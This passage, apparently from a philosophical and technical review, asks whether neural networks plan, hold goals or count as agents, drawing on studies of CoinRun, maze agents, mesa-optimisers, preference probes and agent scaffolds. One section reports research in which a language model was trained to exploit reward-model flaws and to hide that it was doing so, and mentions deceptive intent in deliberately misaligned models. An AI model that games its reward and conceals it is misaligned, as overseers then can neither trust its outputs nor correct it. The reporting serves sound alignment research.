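The results do support the objection that the planning is narrow. The attention heads that matter for rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that larger models acquire separate planning mechanisms for different tasks, rather than a single shared one. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. But a system can plan even if it does so in only one domain, as a satellite navigation system does for road journeys. Narrowness limits how far we can generalise from Sokoban to other tasks, but it doesn't show that any of the three conditions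 is unmet.

The objection that these are mere heuristics is more serious, because a heuristic can go straight from a cue to an action without considering alternatives. But this explanation fits the Sokoban agent poorly. The agent improves when given time to think, which a fixed response to the board wouldn't obviously do. It also adapted its plans in levels unlike those it trained on, including some with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through. It may well extend its routes by a simple local rule, such as moving to the next free square, but many ordinary search algorithms also work by repeating a simple rule until a route connects.

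The objection is stronger against the language model results. A chain of associations could lead from carrots to "rabbit", and from "rabbit" to "like a", without the model evaluating how the line would turn out. Researchers could test this by asking for a second line that mentions no animals. If the model then represented "habit" more strongly than "rabbit" at the line break, they could look for the computation that ruled out "rabbit" and check whether blocking it brought the word back. They would also need to vary the request, because a model could learn to suppress animal words without considering how the line would end.

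## Goals in the training objective and goals in the network

A plan needs something to aim at. The Sokoban agent's routes end at the targets, and it is natural to say that its goal is to solve the puzzle, since its training rewarded it for that. But "goal" can mean four different things:

- The designer's intention is what the people who build a system want it to do.
- The training objective is the reward or loss that the training program calculates.
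- A represented goal is a state that the network represents and acts to bring about.
- An apparent goal is a pattern that an observer reads into the network's behaviour.

Suppose engineers want a robot to keep a kitchen clean and reward it whenever a camera detects no crumbs. After training, the robot might represent a clean floor and work towards it. Or it might only have a habit of driving along the skirting boards, where crumbs happened to lie in the training kitchen. In either case, an observer could say that the robot is trying to clean the floor.

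The wiring alone doesn't determine any of these. The first two are facts about people and their training program. The other two depend on the weights, since a copy of the robot's network with random weights would move aimlessly around the kitchen. MuZero has search built in, but it still has to learn which states to value.

### An agent that runs past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent's apparent goal can differ from its training objective. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

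Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, trained a similar agent that reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent reached it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate of 59% is therefore almost no evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin.

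The reward was correct, but in the training levels reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event, so an agent pursuing either goal earned the same reward. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The reward rule was the same in all these cases, and the difference in behavior came from the training data.

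Even "the end of the level" is ambiguous, because the agent might be heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. If the actor's moves had followed this estimate, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back. Instead, it ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so the actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward.

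Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing some goal. They compare how probable its path is for an agent that pursues a reward R, averaged over many possible rewards, with how probable it is for an arbitrary fixed rule:

p(path | agent) = Σ_R p(path | R) · p(R)

In a small grid world, one agent reliably went to the place where its target used to be. The formula gave a probability of over 99.9% that this agent was goal-directed, compared with 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. This separates an agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. But the formula uses only the agent's path, so it detects an apparent goal. It can't distinguish an agent that represents the end of the level as a place to reach from one that has a habit of pressing "right".

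### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The same project produced agents that look for cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of one of these agents. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

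Three distances, including the distance from the fork in the route to the cheese, predicted whether the agent would go to the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. Its behaviour fits two goals, each triggered by different situations, better than it fits one fixed goal.

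The network has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every location in an image. About halfway through, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid out like the maze. The network would have these grids even without training, but what they contain depends on training. In 11 of the channels, high values mark the position of the cheese.

Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 channels with the same channels from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They then set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

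The edits only partly controlled the agent. The researchers scored each edit by the typical probability of a step along the direct route to the chosen square, averaged over all squares. Editing one channel gave 0.647 and editing all eleven gave 0.695, but moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Sending the agent to places far from its usual route to the corner was also harder.

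These channels meet part of the definition of a represented goal, since they represent where the cheese is and the agent acts on that information. But the edits may redirect the agent without changing its goal, by making it detect cheese where there is none, as a false bakery sign can redirect a hungry person.

Another experiment supports this interpretation. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference often made the agent behave as if it couldn't see the cheese, but adding it didn't make the agent seek cheese any more. If the difference measured how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should probably have had some effect. The channels look more like information used in pursuing a goal. Later layers would then produce the pursuit of cheese by turning a marked location into moves, but the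 researchers did not trace how.

### Networks that learn to optimise

The CoinRun agent might run right without considering any alternative. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues discuss networks that do consider alternatives. They point out that training can optimise a system for a purpose without making the system itself an optimiser. For example, training adjusts an image classifier until it labels pictures correctly, but the classifier doesn't search for anything when it labels a picture.

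Training could also produce a network that runs an optimisation algorithm of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the training algorithm that produced it the base optimiser. The network's search would have its own objective, which might differ from the training objective. A network can also pursue the wrong goal without any internal search, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

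One well-studied example of learned optimisation doesn't involve acting in a world at all. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3, and the network has to predict the number that goes with 3. It could fit a line y = wx to the two pairs by gradient descent, the method that training itself uses. Starting from w = 0, one step on half the squared error gives

w = η · Σ_i y_i · x_i

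With η = 0.1, w becomes 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so the prediction is 3. A second step raises w to 1.5, and further steps bring it closer to 2, which gives the right answer, 6.

An attention head without the softmax can carry out the first step. With a query of 3 and keys of 1 and 2, its scores are 3 and 6. If its values are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, it outputs 3 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.4 = 3, the same prediction. The line exists only in what the network computes from this prompt.

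*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, reports strong evidence that training can produce transformers that use gradient descent to fit a line to the examples in a prompt. They trained transformers made only of attention layers on simple line-fitting problems, and the deeper ones learned an accelerated version of gradient descent. Training put this optimisation into the weights, but all it optimises is how well a line fits the examples in the prompt. It gives the network no preference about anything outside the prompt.

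Researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn, even in these simple cases. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the example, the slope at w = 0 is −10 and the curvature is 5, so such a method could reach w = 10 / 5 = 2 in one step.

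It is harder to show that ordinary language models learn from prompts by gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that, for functions in general, it is hard to define what "learning gradient descent" would mean. Before *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), one paper had argued that GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent, and another had questioned whether pretrained transformers do. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes another version for classification tasks, kernel gradient descent, which can fit curves as well as straight lines.

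Induction heads offer a simpler explanation than learned optimisation for much of what language models learn from a prompt. They find an earlier match for the current token and copy whatever followed it, without minimising any error. The case for learned optimisation is therefore good for small networks trained on regression but unsettled for ordinary language models.

### A hidden objective in a language model

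Training a language model on a narrow objective can change its behaviour in other situations. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its score in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray the opponent, and then also behaved more selfishly in unrelated tests, such as dividing a sum of money.

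In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an unwanted objective to see whether other researchers could find it. AI companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human ratings. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. According to one document, these models give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Marks and colleagues then trained Claude to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

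The model also began to exploit the other five flaws, although no training had rewarded it for that. It even exploited flaws that it first read about in the prompt. For example, after reading a news article claiming that reward models favor code blocks, it put an unnecessary one in an answer about solar panels. To check whether the model had only become more suggestible, the researchers also tried articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The model was more likely to follow a preference if the article attributed it to reward models.

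Forty-seven separate habits wouldn't explain these results. Marks and colleagues define an objective by consistent behaviour across many settings, including new ones, and don't require the network to represent it. By that definition, they have shown an apparent goal, though an unusually robust one.

Four teams who didn't know about the objective then investigated the model:

| Team | What it used | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
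|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model internals and training data | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | model internals and training data | 31 | yes |
| 3 | the model's answers and training data | 10 | yes |
| 4 | the model's answers only | more than 70 | no |

The three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. Sparse autoencoder features helped teams 1 and 2 find them, although team 1 could have used a simpler search by meaning instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes how much the teams' success depended on access to the training data.

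The teams therefore learned about the goal largely from the training regime, even when they started by examining the network's internals. This approach might not work for an objective that develops by accident, because no document would describe it. Comparing four teams of different sizes also gives only weak evidence about which method is best. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) provides a similar model so that other researchers can test their methods on it.

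### Preferences and a sense of how things are going

A model may also have preferences that nobody deliberately trained into it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had two models choose between two tasks and calculated a score for each task from their choices. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from activations at the end of each task description. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 in Qwen 3.5 122B.

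The probe might only have learned which topics the models tend to choose. To test this, Gilg and colleagues changed the persona, the character the model plays. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and recorded the probe's score after an answer that complied with the request. The probe scored the harmless versions higher by 4.52 on average when Gemma played its usual assistant, but scored the harmful versions higher by 1.15 when it played an evil character. A similar probe on a separate network that only encodes text still scored the harmless versions higher, so the description of the task and persona doesn't easily explain the switch.

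The researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of this edit. A random direction had no effect.

The evil character's preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, but the probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of +0.24. This correlation is weak, but it should have been negative if the probe always read out the assistant's preferences. The two characters evidently share part of a representation, which raises the question of whether the preferences belong to the model or to the persona.

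These results have limited generality. The same kind of edit didn't control choices in Qwen, and a probe trained on Qwen's usual assistant was almost uninformative about a version trained to be a sadist. The direction in Gemma also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as approval. Choosing between two descriptions is also a narrow kind of behaviour. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) uses a broader method, comparing models' stated preferences with their behaviour in a virtual environment.

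In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) looked for the effects of reward itself by training language models to move through a maze of emoji. They chose emoji with no obvious good or bad associations; one brought a reward and another a penalty. They then found the direction that distinguished activations on rewarded paths from those on other paths, and did the same for penalised paths. The two directions were nearly opposite.

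Adding the penalty direction made the models refuse more requests, express more doubt and keep backtracking in their reasoning, even on tasks unrelated to the maze. It had the same effects on models that had never been trained on the maze. Training had apparently connected the emoji to a way of evaluating situations that the models already had. Ordinary training on examples gave largely the same results as reinforcement learning, so the results don't depend on reward alone.

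Han, Chalmers and Izmailov interpret the axis as an estimate of how well things are going for the system, relative to its goals. They don't claim that the model experiences anything. An estimate of success is not a goal, because it doesn't specify what counts as success. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that such states could also be desires, beliefs about what is valuable, or representations of a character's feelings in role-play.

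### Wanting something and representing it

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains why these possibilities are hard to tell apart. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Once we know which proposition it represents, we still need to know its attitude to that proposition. A network that represents a war might have the war as its goal, believe that it has started, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

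J-lens readings may not distinguish recognising someone else's deception from intending to deceive, because both could make the same words more readable. Dehaene and colleagues mention that words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared in J-space when Claude received fabricated search results. They also mention signs of deceptive intent in models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

Probes don't obviously solve the problem, because they require examples with known answers. A researcher can check whether a board has a black tile on a certain square, but has no independent record of a network's goals. Gilg and colleagues used the model's choices as the known answers, so their method depends on the model's behaviour as well as its representations.

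Chalmers describes a principle on which a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. So we can't work out a system's goal from its actions without some idea of its beliefs.

Chalmers thinks that a thermostat plausibly has a goal in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. Suppose the room is at 75 degrees and the thermostat is set to 70, so the heater is off. Shifting the sensor so that it reads 10 degrees too low would make the heater run until the room reaches 80. Raising the setting to 80 would have the same effect. The first edit changes what the thermostat represents as true and the second changes its goal, but we could tell them apart only if the thermostat also used the reading for something else, such as a display, which would show 65 right after the first edit and 75 right after the second.

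The maze agent can only move, so it has no such display. A language model can answer questions, so researchers could steer Gemma towards a harmful task and then ask it to describe the task. If it now described the task as harmless, the steering would have changed something like a belief. If it still described the task as harmful but chose it anyway, the steering would more likely have changed a preference. Gilg and colleagues found that steering along the same direction makes the model less likely to point out ethical problems, which fits either explanation.

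The useful test of the functional welfare axis is whether it affects what the model continues to do. Williams argues that pleasant states should motivate a system to continue or repeat what it is doing, and unpleasant ones to stop or avoid it. The backtracking and refusals fit this, but ordinary uncertainty could also cause them. A better experiment would activate the penalty direction during only one of two equally good activities and let the model choose between them. If the direction works like an unpleasant state, the model should leave that activity sooner and avoid it later.

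Researchers can also change a belief without changing the goal. Marks and colleagues did this when they told their model about a new preference of reward models. The model's behaviour changed as one would expect if its goal were to satisfy reward models, which makes this the best evidence of a goal among these language model experiments. To test whether the network represents that goal, they could look for an internal variable that specifies whose preferences to satisfy and switch it from reward models to mathematicians. The model should then follow the mathematicians' preferences but still give the same answers about what each group likes.

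## Agency and the system that has it

On Daniel Dennett's view in *True Believers* (1981), one could say that a network has a goal without first finding a variable inside it. He describes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People do this with chess programs, for example when they expect a program to leave a knight alone because taking it would lose a rook.

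Dennett argues that a system really does have beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but thinks that only the success of such predictions can confirm it. On this view, neither a network's architecture nor its learned computation determines whether it is an agent. Examining the network's internals could explain why the predictions succeed, but if they succeed well enough, it couldn't show that the network isn't an agent.

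Someone who accepts this still has a reason to examine the agent's computation. The CoinRun agent's moves in training, for example, fitted both "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end". When past behaviour fits two goals, it can't settle which one will predict behaviour in new situations, but knowledge of the agent's computation might.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defends the opposite view, which he calls psychologism. He argues that two systems could behave identically whatever anyone said to them, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how they process information.

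Block imagines a machine whose programmers have written down, in a giant table, every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It could pass as an intelligent person, but it only looks things up. Block thinks the programmers are intelligent and the machine isn't.

Block doesn't require a system to think as people do. If Martians reasoned by quite different methods but wrote good journal articles, he would count them as intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows this.

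Block wrote about intelligence, but a table could also list a good move for every situation in a game. A machine using that table would choose good moves without comparing possible futures. If Block is right, researchers have to look inside the network, and knowing its architecture won't be enough, because an MLP can store a table or compute an answer, depending on its weights.

No language model can be Block's machine. If the judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of ten turns, the table would need about 10³⁰ replies. A model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers to store them in, so it must produce most replies by a method that needs less storage. It may still have memorised particular exchanges, so we can infer little about one ability from evidence about another.

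### Agents as systems that would adapt

Seeking a definition that experiments can test, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would change their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider.

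In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice changes so that p is 0.25, going left becomes the better choice, with a chance of 0.70. If the mouse switches after it could have learned about the change, its choice depended on what the choice would bring about.

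Under this definition, a trained network is generally not an agent by itself. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent on its own. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, the network generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the network together with its training process will.

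Language models are a harder case, because they can adapt to new information without changing their weights. If a user tells a capable model in the prompt that the command "north" now moves a robot south, the model may choose "south" to send it north. That would satisfy the definition, at least for that conversation.

The number of agents also depends on which variables a researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system with an actor and a critic, like the CoinRun agent. A detailed model of the system has two agents, a critic that tries to predict the reward and an actor that tries to choose actions that the critic rates highly. A coarser model has one agent, which tries to obtain the reward. Both models are accurate, but someone who left the actor out of the detailed model could wrongly conclude that nothing in the system was trying to influence the world.

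Block's machine would pass this test if its table covered conversations in which someone explains a change. The definition is stricter than one based only on a system's past behavior, because it covers what the system would do in other circumstances, but it doesn't specify how the system has to produce that behavior.

### The world-model theorem

It is sometimes possible to infer from behaviour alone what information a system contains. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. By a world model they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The theorem applies under these conditions:

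- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and every state is reachable from every other.
- There are at least two actions. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent follows a fixed rule without randomness. It can take on goals with up to n stages in order, where n is more than 1, and goals that offer a choice between such sequences.
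- For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

If P is the true probability of some transition, the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time and an ideal agent that can handle goals with 51 stages, the error is at most 0.10. If the agent succeeds only half as often as an ideal one, the bound rises to 0.14. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals have enough stages.

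In the proof, the agent chooses between incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. One goal is to press it ten times and have the door open more than k times, and the other is to have it open k times or fewer. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. When k is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a probability of 65%, but when k is 7, "7 or fewer" is better, at 62%. A good agent therefore switches goals when k rises from 6 to 7, and an observer can infer from this switch that the door opens about 70% of the time.

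Long-term goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect agent's choices needn't reveal anything about these probabilities if it cares only about the next state. They tested their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the last condition, but they could still recover a fairly accurate model from its choices as long as it did well on average.

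The theorem applies to any system that is competent enough, whether it has a component for prediction, like MuZero, or is an ordinary stack of layers without one. It doesn't require layers, recurrence or a built-in model, so a researcher can use it to infer a system's representational content from its behaviour without knowing how the system is built. The method for extracting the model is also the same for every agent, which prevents the researcher from fitting a mapping that supplies the content itself, a weakness of probes.

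But the theorem shows only that the policy as a whole contains the information. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the agent uses a world model to plan. A giant table of good actions would also meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could extract the same probabilities from it. The conditions don't require training either, so a programmer could have supplied the information. Researchers still need to intervene on a network's activations to find out whether it has a separate internal model and consults it before acting.

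Language models also see only part of the world they work in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to less general agents. But nobody has shown that a language model is competent across the full range of goals such a theorem requires, so for now the theorem is better evidence about what a very general agent would have to contain than about any particular chatbot.

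### Weights, instance, persona or scaffold

When someone says that a chatbot is an agent, they may have several systems in mind. Kenton and colleagues' test gives different answers for them:

| Candidate | What it is | Can it adapt without retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | a stored file of numbers | no |
| Running instance | the weights processing one conversation | yes, within that conversation |
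| Persona | the character whose words the instance produces | only if the instance adapts and the character would |
| Model with scaffold | one or more instances with stored text and tools | yes, and across conversations if it keeps notes |

A company can run thousands of conversations on one set of weights at the same time. One instance may be planning a poem while another plans a tax calculation, so neither plan belongs to the weights. The weights contain the abilities and tendencies that all the instances share.

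One instance can also play different characters. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that people should understand a chatbot's talk of itself as role play. If it says it wants to survive, that may be what its character would say, without the model having that desire. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing a guessing game claims to have thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the same answers. Unlike a person, who would normally choose one object at the start, the model may have kept several possibilities open.

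A researcher could now test this by checking whether one object can be read from the model's activations early in the game, and whether swapping it for another there changes the later answers. If both are true, the instance had committed to an object even though the character was invented.

### What post-training adds

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a Claude model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a base model to respond as an assistant. The base model already has J-space, but post-training changes what J-space contains.

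In one prompt, a user says they took some Tylenol and their pain is gone. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the J-lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained model while it was still reading the user's message. With a normal dose, it showed "safe". In the base model, the J-lens showed words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. Both models gave similar answers, but the base model tended not to represent the assistant's reaction until the assistant's turn began.

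The post-trained model also seemed to keep track of when it departed from its usual character. When it played another character, such as a demon or a poet, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of its turn. This didn't happen when it played Claude, and it never happened in the base model. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's answer so that it chose an option it would normally reject. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, so a researcher who read only the answers would have missed the conflict.

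Dehaene and colleagues take the comparison to show that the base model has a workspace but doesn't seem to monitor itself, and that post-training adds the assistant's perspective. The division may be less sharp, because "damn" appeared in 30% of trials with the base model after an instruction not to think about something, compared with 82% with the post-trained model.

These findings fit a version of the role-play account in which training has given one role a special place. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a fairly mundane reason this could happen. A post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's next words, as a base model does, so it can use those positions to prepare its own response. The results don't show that the assistant is a separate agent inside the network. But the base and post-trained models have the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from training,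 and a claim about the assistant's reactions may be false of the base model. Preferences may be only partly specific to the assistant, since Gilg and colleagues found that Gemma's usual assistant and an evil character shared some of the same representation.

### The argument from scaffolds

Some philosophers think the scaffold can supply what the network lacks. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss language agents, which are programs that store beliefs, desires and plans as sentences and repeatedly query a language model about what to do with them. They argue that if global workspace theory is correct, a suitable scaffold could make such an agent conscious without any change to the model. Their claim about access is that the software can meet the conditions for a workspace.

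Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records its observations, beliefs and plans in one long text file. When it has to act, the software retrieves the entries that are most recent, important and relevant. They accept that these agents fall short, because everything goes into the same file, so there are no clearly separate modules and nothing has to compete to get in.

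Their redesign has three modules, one for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans, which work in parallel and connect to a central workspace. At intervals, the software selects 50 items that may enter the workspace: the 10 most striking perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency. The workspace forms plans, is designed to keep them consistent, and sends the results back to the modules for beliefs and for desires and plans.

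They don't think the workspace has to be small. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand wouldn't become unconscious. If a limit is necessary, though, the software could easily cap the workspace at 50 items.

A more serious objection is that about five artificial neurons could come close to meeting the same conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that consciousness may also require something like thought or agency, which they believe language agents have. Their argument therefore depends on more than the architecture, because the same architecture could contain a model that can't think.

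If the scaffold contained an untrained language model, the software could still limit the workspace to 50 items and send its contents to the right places. But the model scores the items for importance and relevance, so the selection would be arbitrary, and the plans would be strings of random tokens. The scaffold guarantees the limit and the routes, while the model's learned computation determines whether anything sensible competes for entry and whether the modules use what they receive.

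*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the workspace as "Debated" for a bare model and "Closer" for a model with a shared memory that feeds modules for perception, planning and action. *Position* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that ordinary agents update an internal state after each step, while a language model in a scaffold may only write text that stands in for such a state. That objection seems too quick, because text can control behaviour, as a shopping list can control what someone buys. The relevant test is whether changing the text changes what the system does.

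### Does the planner plan?

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this for plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They had each of three language models write a plan for each task, then gave the model its plan back and had it carry out the task one step at a time. A rule-based program checked whether the model's actions included every step of the plan in the right order, ignoring extra actions in between.

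The models kept to the plan in only 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. They kept to longer plans less often. On simulated household tasks, Gemma-4-26B kept to about half of its plans with four or five steps, but only 5% of those with six or seven. A component labelled "planner" therefore often doesn't determine the order of the actions that follow. The plans may still have had some influence, because the checker counted a single missing step as a failure, and leaving a plan can be sensible when something unexpected happens.

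When software enforced the structure of the plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on a set of programming tasks. Part of the first increase may be due to extra attempts, because the best method for the household tasks carried out several plans and kept the most promising result. Still, a scaffold can add a kind of planning that the model doesn't reliably perform by itself.

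*From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that software agents still follow much of a standard plan for fixing bugs when nobody has given them one. Two models, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, sometimes reproduced the bug first even when their instructions left that step out, so the habit evidently came from the models and not from the planner.

### Does the memory remember?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, studied agents that save their experience and consult it later, while the model's weights stay the same. The saved text consists of full records of earlier successes and short lessons the model has drawn from them. The researchers emptied the records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the lessons or replaced them with meaningless symbols.

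Interfering with the full records usually made the agents much worse, so the agents did use them, but interfering with the lessons mostly made little difference. This could have been because the records already contained everything useful, so Zhao and colleagues also tested a system that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success on web tasks, but replacing them with symbols such as "%$#&" had almost no effect. The agent apparently benefited from having some text there, whatever the text said.

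The same pattern appeared in models of very different sizes, though on some knowledge questions the agents were about equally sensitive to both kinds of text. So one memory store can work as intended while another in the same diagram does not. He and Wu note that in scaffolds of this kind, the workspace is text passed between calls to a model through an interface that the designers specify. Their test for built-in workspaces is easy to adapt to these scaffolds because a researcher can edit the shared text directly and check whether the next call combines the new information with what it already has.
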